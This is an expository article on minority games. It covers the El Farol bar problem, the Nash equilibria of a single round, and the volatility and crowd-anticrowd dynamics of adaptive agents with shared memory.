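# Minority games: how players who profit from being outnumbered come to coordinate, and how costs change the equilibria

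## The game and the two meanings of coordination

In a minority game, players choose one of two sides at the same time and do better on the less crowded side. Drivers choosing between two roads play something like it, as do animals choosing between two feeding grounds. Minority games belong to game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, though physicists have done most of the work on them. Choosing a side is difficult because the players all face the same situation. If a line of reasoning leads one player to choose left, it leads the others to choose left too, which makes left the more crowded side.

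### The El Farol bar problem

The game grew out of a puzzle about El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe, New Mexico, that in 1988 had Irish music on Thursday nights and was unpleasant when crowded. The economist W. Brian Arthur modeled the weekly decision to go or stay home in *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality* (1994). In his model, one hundred people decide independently whether to go, and the evening is enjoyable if fewer than 60 of them come. They cannot talk beforehand and know only how many came in past weeks. Those who expect fewer than 60 people go, and those who expect more stay home.

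Suppose that everyone uses the same forecasting method. If it predicts an attendance of 40, all 100 people go, and if it predicts 80, nobody goes. Either way the forecast is wrong, because everyone responds to it in the same way. A forecast of exactly 60 leaves everyone undecided. In *The Costs of Miscoordination*, a later commentary on Arthur's paper, the economist Willemien Kets concludes from this that attendance can settle down only if people continue to differ from one another.

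Arthur tested this by simulation. He gave each of the 100 people their own handful of forecasting rules, such as "the same as last week" or "the average of the last four weeks", and had each person act on whichever rule had recently been most accurate for them. Average attendance settled at 60 in every experiment. On average, 40% of the rules in use forecast attendance above 60 and 60% forecast attendance below it, although the rules in use kept changing.

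Arthur's explanation is a feedback between forecasts and attendance. If 70% of the rules in use forecast a crowd for a long stretch, only about 30 people would come. Rules that forecast about 30 would then look accurate, people would follow them, and attendance would climb again. Arthur did not prove this, and he noted that it fails if every available rule can only forecast fewer than 60, because all 100 people would then come every week. Although attendance averaged 60, it kept moving around that threshold, so some evenings were too crowded and others had room to spare.

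Arthur (2004) recalls in *Foreword to The Minority Game* that when he presented the paper, his discussant objected that the problem already had a solution. If each bar-goer decided at random, going with a probability of about 0.6, about 60 would come without any forecasting. Arthur had thought of this and felt it missed the point, because he cared about how people reason when deduction gives them no answer. He had not meant El Farol as a puzzle about getting people to coordinate, though he adds that the minority game is exactly that.

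### From the bar to two equal sides

In 1997 Challet and Zhang, two physicists at the University of Fribourg, simplified the puzzle further in *Emergence of Cooperation and Organization in an Evolutionary Game*. An odd number of players, N, each choose side A or side B. Everyone on the smaller side gets one point and everyone else gets nothing. Then they play again.

*Minority Games*, a review of the field by Yeung and Zhang (2008), lists three changes from Arthur's model. The threshold moved from 60% to one half, which made the two sides interchangeable. Players saw only which side had won, not past attendance. The number of players, N, was odd, which ruled out ties and meant that every round had more losers than winners. Challet and Zhang remark that Arthur's 60% rule seemed to give similar results, though they show no figures for it.

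Unlike the El Farol bar game, the minority game has no safe choice. A player who "stays at home" loses whenever most of the others do the same. In the bar game, staying home is safe. *Extending the El Farol Bar Game with Partial Observability and Incentive Design* (Polenakis, Kastampolidou and Andronikos, 2026) assigns a positive payoff to a quiet evening at the bar, a negative payoff to a crowded one and zero to staying home.

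The game can also be read loosely as a market. If buyers outnumber sellers, the price is high and the sellers do well, and the reverse holds if sellers outnumber buyers. Moro offers this reading in *The Minority Game*, an introductory guide, but qualifies it because the model contains no actual price and real traders do not all face the same payoffs.

### Three players

The smallest interesting case has three players, Ana, Ben and Cleo, who each choose left or right. A player's payoff for the round is 1 if they are on the smaller side and 0 otherwise. If Ana and Ben go left and Cleo goes right, Cleo gets 1 and the other two get 0. If all three go left, the smaller side is empty and everyone gets 0.

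A pure choice is either left or right. A mixed choice assigns a probability to each side, such as 0.7 to left and 0.3 to right, and its payoff is the average under those probabilities. A mixer is a player who gives both sides a positive probability. Game theorists call pure and mixed choices "strategies", but in the physics literature on the minority game, a strategy is a fixed rule that assigns a side to every possible recent history.

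Nash (1950), in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, defined the standard notion of a stable outcome. A set of choices, one for each player, is a Nash equilibrium if no player can gain by changing only their own. Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and pure choices has at least one equilibrium if players may randomize among those choices.

When Ana and Ben are on the left and Cleo is on the right, Cleo would lose her point by moving. If Ana moved to the right, she would join Cleo and leave Ben to win alone on the left, so her score would stay at 0. The same goes for Ben. This is therefore an equilibrium, although only because Ana and Ben are indifferent between staying and moving. All three on the left is not an equilibrium, because any one of them could move to the right and win.

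It is also an equilibrium for each player to choose a side by tossing a fair coin. If Ben and Cleo both toss, Ana wins on the left only when both of them land on the right, which happens a quarter of the time. Her chance on the right is also a quarter, so she can't do better than tossing a coin too. The game has other equilibria, but these two kinds are enough to show the problem. In the first, one player wins every round and the other two never win. In the second, everyone has the same chance of winning, but in a quarter of rounds all three choose the same side and no one gets the point.

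### Net vote, volatility and the coin-toss benchmark

The net vote, written A, measures how lopsided a round is. It counts each player on one side as +1 and each player on the other as −1, and adds them up. If Ana and Ben are on the +1 side and Cleo is on the −1 side, A = 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. If all three are on the +1 side, A = 3. With N players, the number of winners is (N − |A|)/2, so more players win when A is closer to zero.

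Since the sides are interchangeable, the net vote, A, usually averages out to about zero over many rounds, so its spread is more informative than its average. Volatility is the variance of the net vote, σ², divided by the number of players, N. For three players tossing fair coins, A is 3 or −3 in two of the eight equally likely outcomes and 1 or −1 in the other six. The variance is (2 × 9 + 6 × 1)/8 = 3, and dividing by three players gives a volatility of 1. Independent fair coins give the same volatility for any N, so a crowd does better than coin-tossers when its volatility is below 1 and worse when it is above 1.

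Variance measures the group's losses exactly under a slightly different payoff, one of the common ones that Kets (2007) lists in *The minority game*. Each player on the larger side loses A/N and each player on the smaller side gains A/N, where A is the absolute size of the net vote. The players' payoffs add up to −A²/N, so when the net vote averages zero, volatility is the group's average total loss per round.

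Volatility measures waste only when neither side is consistently more popular. If every player chose the same side in every round, volatility would be zero because the net vote would never vary, even though no one would win.

How many winners do coins produce? Look at the round from Ana's position, this time with N = 2k + 1 players in all. If the other 2k split exactly in half, whichever side Ana joins becomes the larger one and she loses. If they split unevenly, her coin puts her on the smaller side half the time. Her chance of winning is therefore half the probability that the others do not tie, which works out to the formula that Sasidevan and Dhar (2012), in *Strategy switches and co-action equilibria in a minority game*, give for random choice:

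$$W_{\text{rand}} = \frac{1}{2} - \binom{N-1}{k}\,2^{-N}$$

For N = 3 this is 1/4, as before. For N = 101 the other hundred players split evenly about 8% of the time, so each player wins with probability 0.4602 and a round has about 46.5 winners on average, out of a possible 50.

Players who choose by coin toss already fill about 93% of the winning places. Cleverer play can add at most three or four winners a round, while a badly organised crowd can end up with almost none. Volatility can make the possible improvement look bigger, because it falls a hundredfold, from 1 to about 0.01, between coin tossing and a perfect split, even though the number of winners rises by only three or four.

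Some papers use another scale. In *Adaptive Competition, Market Efficiency, Phase Transitions and Spin-Glasses*, Savit, Manuca and Riolo measured the spread in the number of players on one side when they compared simulated players with the coin-toss line for N = 101. When one player switches, that number changes by one and the net vote changes by two, so their variances must be multiplied by four to match the ones here. Their coin-toss standard deviation of about 5 corresponds to about 10 for the net vote.

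### Even split and consensus

The literature uses "coordination" for two outcomes at opposite ends of this scale. Moro describes players as coordinating when volatility falls below the coin-toss line, meaning that the two sides are nearly equal. *Games in rigged economies* (Seoane, 2020), which models players who can pay to influence which side wins, uses "full coordination" to mean that everyone chooses the same side. This is closer to everyday usage, in which drivers coordinate by all keeping to the right. In the minority game, players have to "coordinate to differentiate", as Kets puts it. This seems harder than agreeing on one action, because acting on any shared expectation makes it false.

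An even split is the most balanced division, with k players on one side and k + 1 on the other. A consensus is when nearly all players choose the same side. The table compares both with coin-tossing. Its volatility figures apply when left and right are the larger side equally often, so that the net vote averages zero.

| Outcome | Winners per round, N = 3 | Winners per round, N = 101 | Volatility, N = 3 | Volatility, N = 101 |
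|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even split | 1 | 50 | 0.33 | 0.01 |
| Fair coins (average) | 0.75 | 46.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Complete consensus | 0 | 0 | 3 | 101 |

With three players, a lone dissenter makes the split as even as possible, but with 101, having one dissenter is hardly better than complete consensus because only one player wins. Challet and Zhang call this outcome "a huge waste" compared with a 50–51 split, since 49 more players could have joined the lone winner without reducing that winner's payoff.

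The even split is best for the group but not attractive to everyone in it. Sasidevan and Dhar point out that it would be trivial to reach if the players cared only about the total number of winners. They could switch sides at random until they were split into k and k + 1, then stay put. The group would have the maximum number of winners in every round after that, but the k + 1 players on the larger side would never win again. Taking turns would be fairer. If Ana, Ben and Cleo took turns being the one in the minority, each would win a third of the rounds, compared with a quarter if they chose sides by tossing coins. All three would gain, but nobody is there to draw up a rota, and a player whose turn it is to lose gets nothing from that round for following it.

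The first question is how self-interested players reach an even split without a coordinator. Kets divides this into two problems. One is a coordination problem, because there are many even splits (six with only three players) and none stands out. The other is an incentive problem. Players could all toss coins, but anyone who outsmarts the others earns more than they would by tossing a coin, so in repeated play people have a reason to look for patterns in what the others do.

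Nothing in the plain game makes players prefer a consensus. If everyone chooses the same side, nobody wins, and the first player to leave earns a point, so self-interest breaks the consensus up. A preference for consensus has to come from a change in the payoffs, such as the one in Seoane's model, where a player can pay to try to make their own side win. If the price is low enough, others can profit by joining the side the payer is backing, and the minority game can turn into a majority game, in which players do better by choosing the side that most others choose.

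## The Nash equilibria of a single round

Physicists spent about a decade simulating minority games before economists published a full list of the equilibria of a single round. In *Exact solution of a modified El Farol's bar problem* (1999), Marsili, Challet and Zecchina described some of them as a reference point for repeated play, but "without pretending either completeness or rigor". Tercieux and Voorneveld proved which combinations of pure choices are equilibria in *The cutting power of preparation* (2009, first circulated in 2005). In *Congestion, equilibrium and learning* (2007), Kets and Voorneveld added every equilibrium in which at least one player randomizes.

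Coordination here means an even split, since a consensus is never an equilibrium.

### Equilibria in pure choices

With N = 2k + 1 players, the most even split puts k on one side and k + 1 on the other. A player's payoff depends on how many people are on their side, counting themselves. Tercieux and Voorneveld assume that anyone on a side with k + 2 or more members would gain by switching, and that the payoff on a side with exactly k + 1 members is the same whether that side is left or right. The win-or-lose rule, which gives each minority player one point and everyone else nothing, meets both conditions.

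These assumptions imply that a set of pure choices is an equilibrium exactly when it is an even split. Since N is odd, one side always has at least k + 1 members. If it has k + 2 or more, any of them would gain by switching sides, so the choices are not an equilibrium. In an even split, a minority player who switched would join a group of k + 2, which pays less than being in the minority. A majority player who switched would again be in a group of k + 1 and receive the same payoff. No player can gain by switching, so every even split is an equilibrium.

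To count them, pick the k players in the minority and then the side they are on:

$$2\binom{2k+1}{k}$$

That makes 6 equilibria for three players, 20 for five and about 4 × 10²⁹ for 101, which is roughly 16% of the ways 101 people can choose between two sides. If all 101 choose by tossing a coin, they therefore reach a 50–51 split about once in every six rounds, but they have no reason to stay there.

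A Nash equilibrium is strict if every player would be worse off by moving. Kets points out that even splits are not strict, because a player who leaves the majority side makes the other side the majority and still loses, as Ana would in the three-player example. With 51 people on the left and 50 on the right, one such move makes the 50 who stay on the left win and the 50 who were already on the right lose.

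This indifference makes even splits fragile, because they last only if indifferent players happen to stay where they are. Suppose players may make any choice that is a best reply to something the others might do, and that Ana and Ben start on the left and Cleo on the right. Ana and Ben are each indifferent, so either may also go right. If both might go right, Cleo's best reply might be left, so all three may now choose either side. Tercieux and Voorneveld prove that the same happens with any odd number of players.

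### One mixer

A majority player gets the same payoff on both sides, so they can randomize without lowering their payoff. If the other 2k players split into k and k, the remaining player can go left with any probability, and the result is still an equilibrium. Whichever side this player joins becomes the larger one, so under win-or-lose payoffs they never win, and their choice only determines which of the other two groups does.

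Kets and Voorneveld show that no other equilibrium has exactly one mixer. If the other players split unevenly, at least k + 1 of them choose the larger side with certainty, and any of those players would do better on average by switching.

In a one-mixer arrangement, raising the mixer's probability of going left from 0 to 1 moves the players from one even split to another that differs only in the mixer's choice. Kets and Voorneveld prove that a chain of such steps joins any even split to any other, so the equilibria with at most one mixer form a single connected set.

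Suppose Ana and Ben are on the left, Cleo is on the right, and the aim is to reach the mirror image of this split. Ana crosses to the right, which leaves Ben alone on the left. Cleo then crosses to the left, which leaves Ana alone on the right. Ben then crosses to the right, which leaves Cleo alone on the left. No player gained or lost by their own move, but the win passed from Cleo to Ben, then to Ana, then back to Cleo.

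With three players, the whole set of equilibria can be drawn in a cube whose dimensions are the probabilities that Ana, Ben and Cleo go left. Two opposite corners are the unanimous outcomes, and the other six are the two-to-one splits. The one-mixer equilibria are the six edges that touch neither unanimous corner, and they form a closed ring. The equilibrium in which all three toss fair coins is a single point at the center, separate from the ring.

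### Several mixers

For equilibria in which some players randomize, Kets and Voorneveld assume that the two sides give the same payoff when equally crowded, and that payoffs are strictly decreasing, so each extra person on a side lowers what everyone on it gets. The win-or-lose rule violates the second assumption, because a loser gets nothing whether the crowd numbers 51 or 101.

Under these assumptions, all mixers in an equilibrium use the same probability. Suppose Ana and Ben both mix, and hold everyone else's behavior fixed. Ana is willing to randomize only if both sides give her the same expected payoff. The likelier Ben is to go left, the worse left becomes for her and the better right becomes, so only one probability for Ben leaves her indifferent. Apart from each other, Ana and Ben face the same players, so Ben is indifferent only if Ana goes left with that same probability, and the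 two probabilities must be equal.

Now let ℓ players always go left and r always go right, while the other m players go left with probability λ. If f(n) is the payoff on a side with n members, a mixer is indifferent when

$$\sum_{s=0}^{m-1}\binom{m-1}{s}\lambda^s(1-\lambda)^{m-1-s}\,\bigl[f(\ell+1+s)-f(r+m-s)\bigr]=0$$

Here s is the number of other mixers who go left. The bracket compares this mixer's payoff from going left with the payoff from going right.

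With two or more mixers, the equation has a solution only if ℓ and r are both smaller than k. If k players always go left, a mixer who joins them is certain to be in the majority, while one who goes right is in the minority whenever another mixer goes left. Every mixer would therefore always go right, and so would not be mixing. If fewer than k players are fixed on each side, left is the better choice when all the other mixers go right, and the worse choice when they all go left. Left gets steadily less attractive as λ rises, so the two sides have the same expected payoff at exactly one value of λ.

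So no equilibrium has exactly two mixers, because the other 2k − 1 players would be fixed and one side would have at least k of them. If equal numbers are fixed on the two sides, each mixer chooses either side with probability 1/2. When nobody is fixed, all players mix this way, and Kets notes that this is the only equilibrium in which all players behave alike.

### Checking the win-or-lose rule

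With three players it is easy to see that the win-or-lose rule gives the same equilibria. Let q and r now be the probabilities that Ben and Cleo go left. Ana wins on the left if both of them go right, and on the right if both go left, so the advantage of left is

$$(1-q)(1-r)-qr = 1-q-r$$

Let q and r be the probabilities that Ben and Cleo go left. Ana prefers left if q + r is below 1, prefers right if it is above 1 and is indifferent if it equals 1. If all three players mix, each pair of probabilities must add up to 1, so all three are one half. If Ana always goes left, Ben is indifferent only if Cleo never goes left, so Ben and Cleo cannot both mix. If only Cleo mixes, Ana and Ben must be on opposite sides. Kets and Voorneveld derive the same list of equilibria for strictly decreasing payoffs.

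The lists are the same because the payoff for being in a group of two does not affect any player's choice. If Ben and Cleo are on different sides, Ana will be in a group of two whichever side she picks. If they are on the same side, she will be either alone or in a group of three, so only the difference between those two payoffs affects her choice. Any three-player rule that pays more for being alone than for being in a group of three therefore has the same equilibria.

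The general argument also holds for larger groups. It requires that left become less attractive to a mixer as the others become more likely to choose it. Under the win-or-lose rule, this is true whenever fewer than k players are fixed on each side. The table lists the equilibria for five players, leaving out mirror images.

| Fixed players | Mixers | Chance that a mixer goes left | Chance that a fixed player wins | Chance that a mixer wins | Winners per round |
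|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 left, 3 right | 0 | n/a | 1 on the left, 0 on the right | n/a | 2 |
| 2 left, 2 right | 1 | any λ | 1 − λ on the left, λ on the right | 0 | 2 |
| 1 left, 1 right | 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.75 |
| 1 left | 4 | 0.347 | 0.568 | 0.278 | 1.68 |
| None | 5 | 0.5 | n/a | 0.3125 | 1.56 |

In the fourth row, one player always goes left, so the mixers go left only about a third of the time. The fixed player wins about twice as often as each mixer. A mixer who copied the fixed player by always going left would win no more often than before.

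### What the equilibria are worth

Under win-or-lose payoffs, three players together earn one point per round at an even split and 3/4 of a point on average when they all toss coins. This gap depends on the payoffs. *Securing Equal Share* (2024) uses a three-player minority game in which the lone player gets 1, the other two lose half a point each and everyone gets 0 if all three agree. The payoffs always sum to zero, so the group does equally well at every equilibrium. A player still gets one point more for being alone than for being in a group of three, so the equilibria are the same as under win-or-lose payoffs. Under the rule that each player gains or loses A/N, the group loses 1/3 per round at an even split and 1 on average with coins. An even split is therefore more efficient than coin-tossing only if the group does worse when all three agree than when they split, as it does under most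 of the payoff rules in this literature.

### Who takes which side

Players who know every equilibrium still don't know which one to play. This equilibrium selection problem is severe in the minority game. Kets and Voorneveld contrast the even splits with a common view, which they trace to the game theorists Harsanyi and Selten, that rational players in identical positions will reason identically and so choose alike. In an even split, identical players choose differently, and some win while others lose. Only the coin-toss equilibrium treats everyone the same, and under win-or-lose payoffs it has the fewest winners of any equilibrium in the table.

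Kets explains that game theorists' standard ways of choosing among equilibria don't help here. No even split is better for everyone than another, since they all have k winners and a change of winners always hurts somebody. No even split is safer than the rest, either. With three players, each player wins in exactly two of the six even splits.

Precedent is not much help either. Drivers who all kept to the right yesterday have every reason to do so today, but a minority-game player who lost yesterday has no such reason to repeat their choice. Kets contrasts the minority game with route-choice games, in which drivers spread over several roads until travel times are equal. Those drivers also have to divide themselves among the roads, but once they have, they are all equally well off.

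In some related games, a player can benefit from announcing a choice and sticking to it. In a market entry game, for example, players either enter a market of limited capacity or take a safe payoff outside it, and a reputation for always entering can keep others out. Kets argues that this fails in the minority game. If k players commit to the left and k to the right, the last player loses on either side, so the others cannot use threats to influence that player's choice, and none of the 2k committed players has secured a win.

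The rules of the plain game don't allow players to communicate, but if they did, two players could win more often by coordinating. Marsili and colleagues describe a contract in which two players toss one coin, and the result sends one left and the other right. If Ana and Ben do this while Cleo tosses her own coin, Ana and Ben each win half the time, compared with a quarter if all three toss separately, and Cleo loses every round. Neither Ana nor Ben would want to break the contract after seeing the coin, because that would put both of them on the same side.

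The problem also arises in other games. *Competitive exploration in structured environments* (2026) studies two identical agents who choose how much to explore, and finds equilibria in which one stays put while the other explores. Nothing in the game determines which one explores. In one setting, these unequal equilibria exist at a reward ratio of 2.1 but not at 2.15, where the only equilibrium is for both agents to explore. In the minority game, by contrast, the even splits remain equilibria under any payoffs that meet Tercieux and Voorneveld's two conditions.

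### Improving one player at a time

The minority game is a congestion game, a type of game that Rosenthal introduced in 1973. Players in a congestion game choose among shared facilities, such as roads, and the payoff from each depends on how many people use it. Every game of this type has a potential function, which assigns a single number to each arrangement of the players. When one player moves, the potential changes by exactly as much as that player's payoff. If n₁ players are on the left and n₂ on the right, a potential for the minority game is

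$$U = \sum_{j=1}^{n_1} f(j) + \sum_{j=1}^{n_2} f(j)$$

A player who moves from left to right removes the term f(n₁), their payoff before the move, and adds f(n₂ + 1), their payoff after it.

Under win-or-lose payoffs, the potential is k plus the number of winners, so any player who gains by moving adds one winner, whether or not they care about the others. Under the A/N rule, the potential is −A²/2N, half the group's total payoff, so selfish moves bring the net vote closer to zero.

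If players make improving moves one at a time, the moves must eventually run out, because each one raises the potential and the number of arrangements is finite. They stop at a pure equilibrium, which here means an even split. If 101 players start on the left and anyone who can gain crosses over in turn, exactly 50 will move. This process selects an equilibrium arbitrarily, since the 50 who happen to move first win and the other 51 get nothing.

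Kets and Voorneveld show that the equilibria with at most one mixer are exactly the arrangements that maximize the potential. Equilibria with several mixers have a lower potential, because the mixers sometimes produce an uneven split by chance. The coin-toss equilibrium is also easy to upset. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo are all tossing coins and Ana decides always to go left. Her chance of winning is still a quarter, but Ben can now raise his from a quarter to a half by always going right. The group then has a winner in every round, but Cleo never wins.

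The potential function guarantees an even split only if players move one at a time. If all 101 start on the left and cross at once, they all end up on the right, with just as good a reason to go back. In a repeated minority game everyone chooses simultaneously, so whether players reach an even split depends on how they learn.

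## Adaptive agents with a shared memory, 1997 to 1999

The players in Challet and Zhang's 1997 model all see the same short record of which side won recently, and each follows whichever of a few fixed rules has done best so far, without knowing anything about equilibria. Coordination again means an even split. In simulations, these players could come closer to an even split than players who toss coins, but only if the length of the record suited the number of players.

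### The learning rule

Before each round, every player sees which side won each of the last M rounds. M is the players' memory, and there are 2^M possible histories. With M = 2 there are four: left-left, left-right, right-left and right-right, with the most recent winner last.

A response table assigns one of the two sides to each of the 2^M possible histories, so there are 2^(2^M) different tables. There are 16 tables for M = 2, 256 for M = 3, 65,536 for M = 4 and more than four billion for M = 5.

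At the start, each player receives a few of these tables at random and keeps them for the whole game. Every round then has four steps:

1. Each player looks up the current history in their highest-scoring table and goes to the side it names, tossing a coin if tables tie.
2. The less crowded side wins, and each player on it gets a point.
3. Every table that named the winning side also gets a point, whether or not its owner used it.
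4. The winning side joins the history and the oldest entry drops out.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo play with M = 2 and hold two tables each:

| Last two winners | Ana 1 | Ana 2 | Ben 1 | Ben 2 | Cleo 1 | Cleo 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left, left | left | right | right | left | left | right |
| Left, right | left | right | left | right | right | left |
| Right, left | left | left | left | left | right | right |
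| Right, right | right | left | right | right | right | right |

The game needs an invented history to begin, say left-right. All the scores are zero, so coin tosses decide which tables the players use first. If everyone happens to pick their first table, play goes like this:

| Round | History | Tables in use | Ana, Ben, Cleo | Winning side | Tables that gain a point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | left, right | Ana 1, Ben 1, Cleo 1 | left, left, right | right | Ana 2, Ben 2, Cleo 1 |
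| 2 | right, right | Ana 2, Ben 2, Cleo 1 | left, right, right | left | Ana 2 |
| 3 | right, left | Ana 2, Ben 2, Cleo 1 | left, left, right | right | Cleo 1, Cleo 2 |
| 4 | left, right | Ana 2, Ben 2, Cleo 1 | right, right, right | left (empty) | Ana 1, Ben 1, Cleo 2 |

After round 1, Ana and Ben both switch to their second tables, which each earned a point for listing the winning side, right. The point is misleading, because if only one of them had gone right, that player would still have lost. In round 4 the left-right history recurs. Right won the last time this history occurred, so all three players go right and nobody wins.

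### The volatility curve

Challet and Zhang simulated 1,001 players with memories of 6, 8 and 10 rounds. The number of players on each side varied less as memory grew, which they took to mean that more "intelligent" players cope better with one another. They also mixed players with memories from 1 to 10 rounds in one game, with five tables each. Players with longer memories won more often, but the advantage levelled off at about 6 rounds.

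Savit and colleagues found that longer memories help the group only up to a point. They gave 101 players two tables each and ran 32 games of 10,000 rounds for each memory length M, with new tables for each game. With short memories, volatility was far above the coin-toss level and varied widely from game to game. It was below that level at M = 5 and lowest at M = 6. With longer memories, it rose slowly back towards the coin-toss level.

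They then varied the number of players from 11 to 1,001. The best memory was longer in bigger crowds, but the results fell on nearly the same curve when they plotted volatility against the information ratio:

$$\alpha = \frac{2^M}{N}$$

Volatility depends on α, the number of possible histories divided by the number of players. It is high when α is small, lowest when α is a little under one half, and close to the coin-toss level when α is large.

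Whole-number memories locate the minimum only roughly, because for 101 players α jumps from 0.32 at M = 5 to 0.63 at M = 6. Savit and colleagues put the minimum near α = 0.5. In *The Structure of Adaptive Competition in Minority Games*, Manuca, Li and colleagues used fractional memories to reach the values of α in between. They merged some pairs of histories that differed only in their oldest entry, so that players could not tell them apart. Merging 16 pairs at M = 6, for example, leaves 48 histories and an effective memory of about 5.6.

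With this finer scale, volatility for 101 players was lowest between about M = 5.2 and M = 5.7. After considering other crowd sizes, Manuca and colleagues moved their estimate of the critical ratio to about 0.35. The lowest point also depends somewhat on the size of the crowd. Chakraborti, Challet and colleagues show in *Statistical mechanics of competitive resource allocation using agent-based models* that it gets deeper and shifts to smaller α as the crowd grows. A later analytical solution gives the critical point for an infinitely large crowd.

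Adding players without lengthening their memory lowers α. With M = 5, a group of 11 has an α of 2.9 and does about as well as coin-tossers. At 101 players α is 0.32, close to the best value, and at 1,001 it is 0.03, where volatility is far above the coin-toss level. When α is this low, the typical size of the net vote grows in proportion to N, so doubling the number of players doubles the volatility. Above the critical ratio, the net vote grows only with √N, as it does for coin-tossers, so adding players barely changes volatility.

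To stay near the minimum, players need one more round of memory each time their number doubles. A group of 1,001 players therefore does best with a memory of eight or nine rounds.

### Why players overreact when α is small

The trouble in round 4 of the three-player example also arises in large crowds. Savit and colleagues explain it by following a single history, such as left-right, each time it comes up. The first time, the scores favor neither answer, so the crowd splits about as evenly as if each player had tossed a coin. If right wins, every table that answers right to this history gains a point.

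About half the players hold two tables that give different choices for this history. A quarter hold two that both give right, and a quarter hold two that both give left. The next time left-right comes up, the new point tips the players whose tables differ towards right. If they all follow it, three quarters of the players go right and left wins easily. The tables that give left then gain a point, which cancels the earlier one. On the third appearance the scores are level again and the cycle restarts.

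Physicists call this period-two dynamics. Players split fairly evenly on odd-numbered occurrences of a history and lopsidedly on even-numbered ones. With 101 players, a three-quarters majority leaves only about 25 winners, little more than half the average when everyone chooses by coin toss.

Giving players more tables makes the swings larger. Manuca and colleagues worked out the extreme case in which everyone holds every possible table. On every even-numbered appearance of a given history, each player's best table gives the side that won the last time that history appeared, so they all choose it and lose. Everyone therefore chooses the same side in half the rounds. Volatility is then (N + 1)/2 for N players, or 51 for 101 players.

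The same cycle removes any useful pattern from the record. Because the winning side alternates, each history is followed by left and right wins about equally often. For 101 players with M = 4, Savit and colleagues confirmed that the last four winners did not help predict the next one. The last five did, but the players could see only four. No player won more than half the time in this range.

Manuca and colleagues found that below the critical ratio, the players who did best had two nearly identical tables. Having almost no choice of table kept them from switching with everyone else. Above the critical ratio this no longer helped, and the players whose tables differed most from other people's did best.

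Longer memories weaken the cycle because more happens between two appearances of the same history. Manuca and colleagues give a rough calculation. About 2^M rounds pass before a history returns. In each of them, the gap between the scores of a player's two tables goes up by one with probability 1/4, goes down by one with probability 1/4 and otherwise stays the same. The chance that the gap ends up where it started is roughly 1/√(2^M), so about N/√(2^M) players still react to the last result. They dominate the round only if there are more of them than the usual random imbalance of about √N:

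$$\frac{N}{\sqrt{2^M}} > \sqrt{N} \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \frac{2^M}{N} < 1$$

This puts the change near α = 1 rather than one third, but it explains why the ratio of histories to players matters. In simulations with 101 players, the cycle faded as memory grew. With very short memories, the winning side almost always flipped between an odd-numbered appearance of a history and the next even-numbered one. At M = 5, it flipped about 70% of the time.

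### Crowds and opposing crowds

The critical value depends on 2^M, the number of histories, even though the number of tables, 2^(2^M), is vastly larger. Challet and Zhang explain in their 1998 follow-up, *On the Minority Game*, that this is because most tables are near-copies of other tables. Two tables that disagree about only one history nearly always give the same answer. If they disagree about half the histories, one table's answer doesn't help predict the other's. If they disagree about every history, they always give opposite answers.

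Challet and Zhang show that a set of tables in which any two are either unrelated or mirror images has at most 2 × 2^M members. When they dealt tables only from such a set, the volatility curve hardly changed. For 101 players with two tables each, the 202 tables dealt are many copies of a few kinds when memory is short, and a thin sample of many kinds when it is long:

| Memory | α | Really different tables | Average copies of each among 202 | Volatility |
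|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.04 | 8 | 25 | far above 1 |
| 5 | 0.32 | 64 | 3 | below 1, near the minimum |
| 10 | 10.1 | 2,048 | 0.1 | slightly below 1 |

Hart, Jefferies and colleagues, in *Crowd-anticrowd theory of the Minority Game*, turned this into an account of the whole curve. Players using the same table form a crowd, because they always choose the same side. Players using its mirror image form an opposing crowd, or anticrowd, which always chooses the other side. Equal crowds cancel out, so only the difference between them adds to the net vote. If n players use a table and n′ use its mirror image, the variance of the net vote is roughly the sum over all such pairs:

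$$\sigma^2 \approx \sum_{\text{pairs}} (n-n')^2$$

When M = 2, there are four pairs. Everyone who holds a copy of the highest-scoring table uses it, which is about 24 of the 101 players. Its mirror image has the lowest score, so only the one or two players with no better table use it. Hart and colleagues' crowd-size formula gives differences of about 22, 16, 9 and 3 for the four pairs. Squaring these, adding them up and dividing by 101 gives a volatility of about 8. This estimate is high because it assumes that the most popular tables always have the highest scores. Assuming no link between popularity and score gives about 4, and individual simulations tend to fall between the two.

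At M = 5, the mirror image of the most popular table is usually popular too, so the two crowds' choices largely cancel. At M = 10, few tables have more than one user, and the mirror image of a table in use often has none. The players then behave almost independently, and volatility returns to nearly 1. Cancellation is never complete, because the tables dealt at the start limit how closely the crowds can match in size.

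Hart and colleagues also measured the crowd sizes in simulated games and put them into the formula, which closely reproduced the volatility for every memory length and number of tables they tried. This shows that unequal crowds account for nearly all of the volatility, but it doesn't test whether the theory can predict the crowd sizes, since those came from the simulations.

Extra tables make players more alike, so they have more trouble dividing into balanced crowds. Challet and Zhang found that the range in which players beat coin-tossing narrowed as they received more tables. The best α rose from about 0.5 with two tables each to 2 with four and 6 with eight. Players with only one table cannot adapt, and Manuca and colleagues found that volatility then scattered around the coin-toss level regardless of memory length.

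### Replacing the history with random numbers

These explanations barely depend on the history being true. In *Irrelevance of memory in the minority game*, Cavagna tested whether it had to be. Before each round, every player received the same random string of M past winners in place of the real one. Players looked up this false history in their best table, and each table gained a point if its answer to it matched the side that actually won. Everything else stayed the same.

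With 101 players, the volatility curve was almost identical to the one with real histories, including the dip below the coin-toss level. But when Cavagna gave every player a different invented history, the dip disappeared and the players did no better than coin-tossers, however long their memory was.

To improve on coin-tossing, the players therefore need a common signal, so that each can settle on a table that tends to oppose the others' responses to it. They don't need to find patterns in past results, and a random number announced to everyone before each round would work nearly as well as those results. M matters mainly because it sets how many different signals there are.

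Cavagna's conclusion that memory was irrelevant went too far. In *Relevance of memory in Minority Games*, Challet and Marsili compared real and random histories at M = 8. They found that real histories gave lower volatility above the critical ratio but made no difference below it. Above the critical ratio, some histories favor one side, so certain sequences of winners come up more often than others. This reduces the effective number of histories, which has the same effect as lowering α and moves the group closer to minimum volatility.

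In *Memory Is Relevant In The Symmetric Phase Of The Minority Game*, Ho, Man and colleagues simulated up to 3,232 players and found that real histories gave higher volatility than random ones when α was below about 0.2. The gap widened as the number of players grew. They argue that differences between runs had hidden this effect in simulations with only 101 players.

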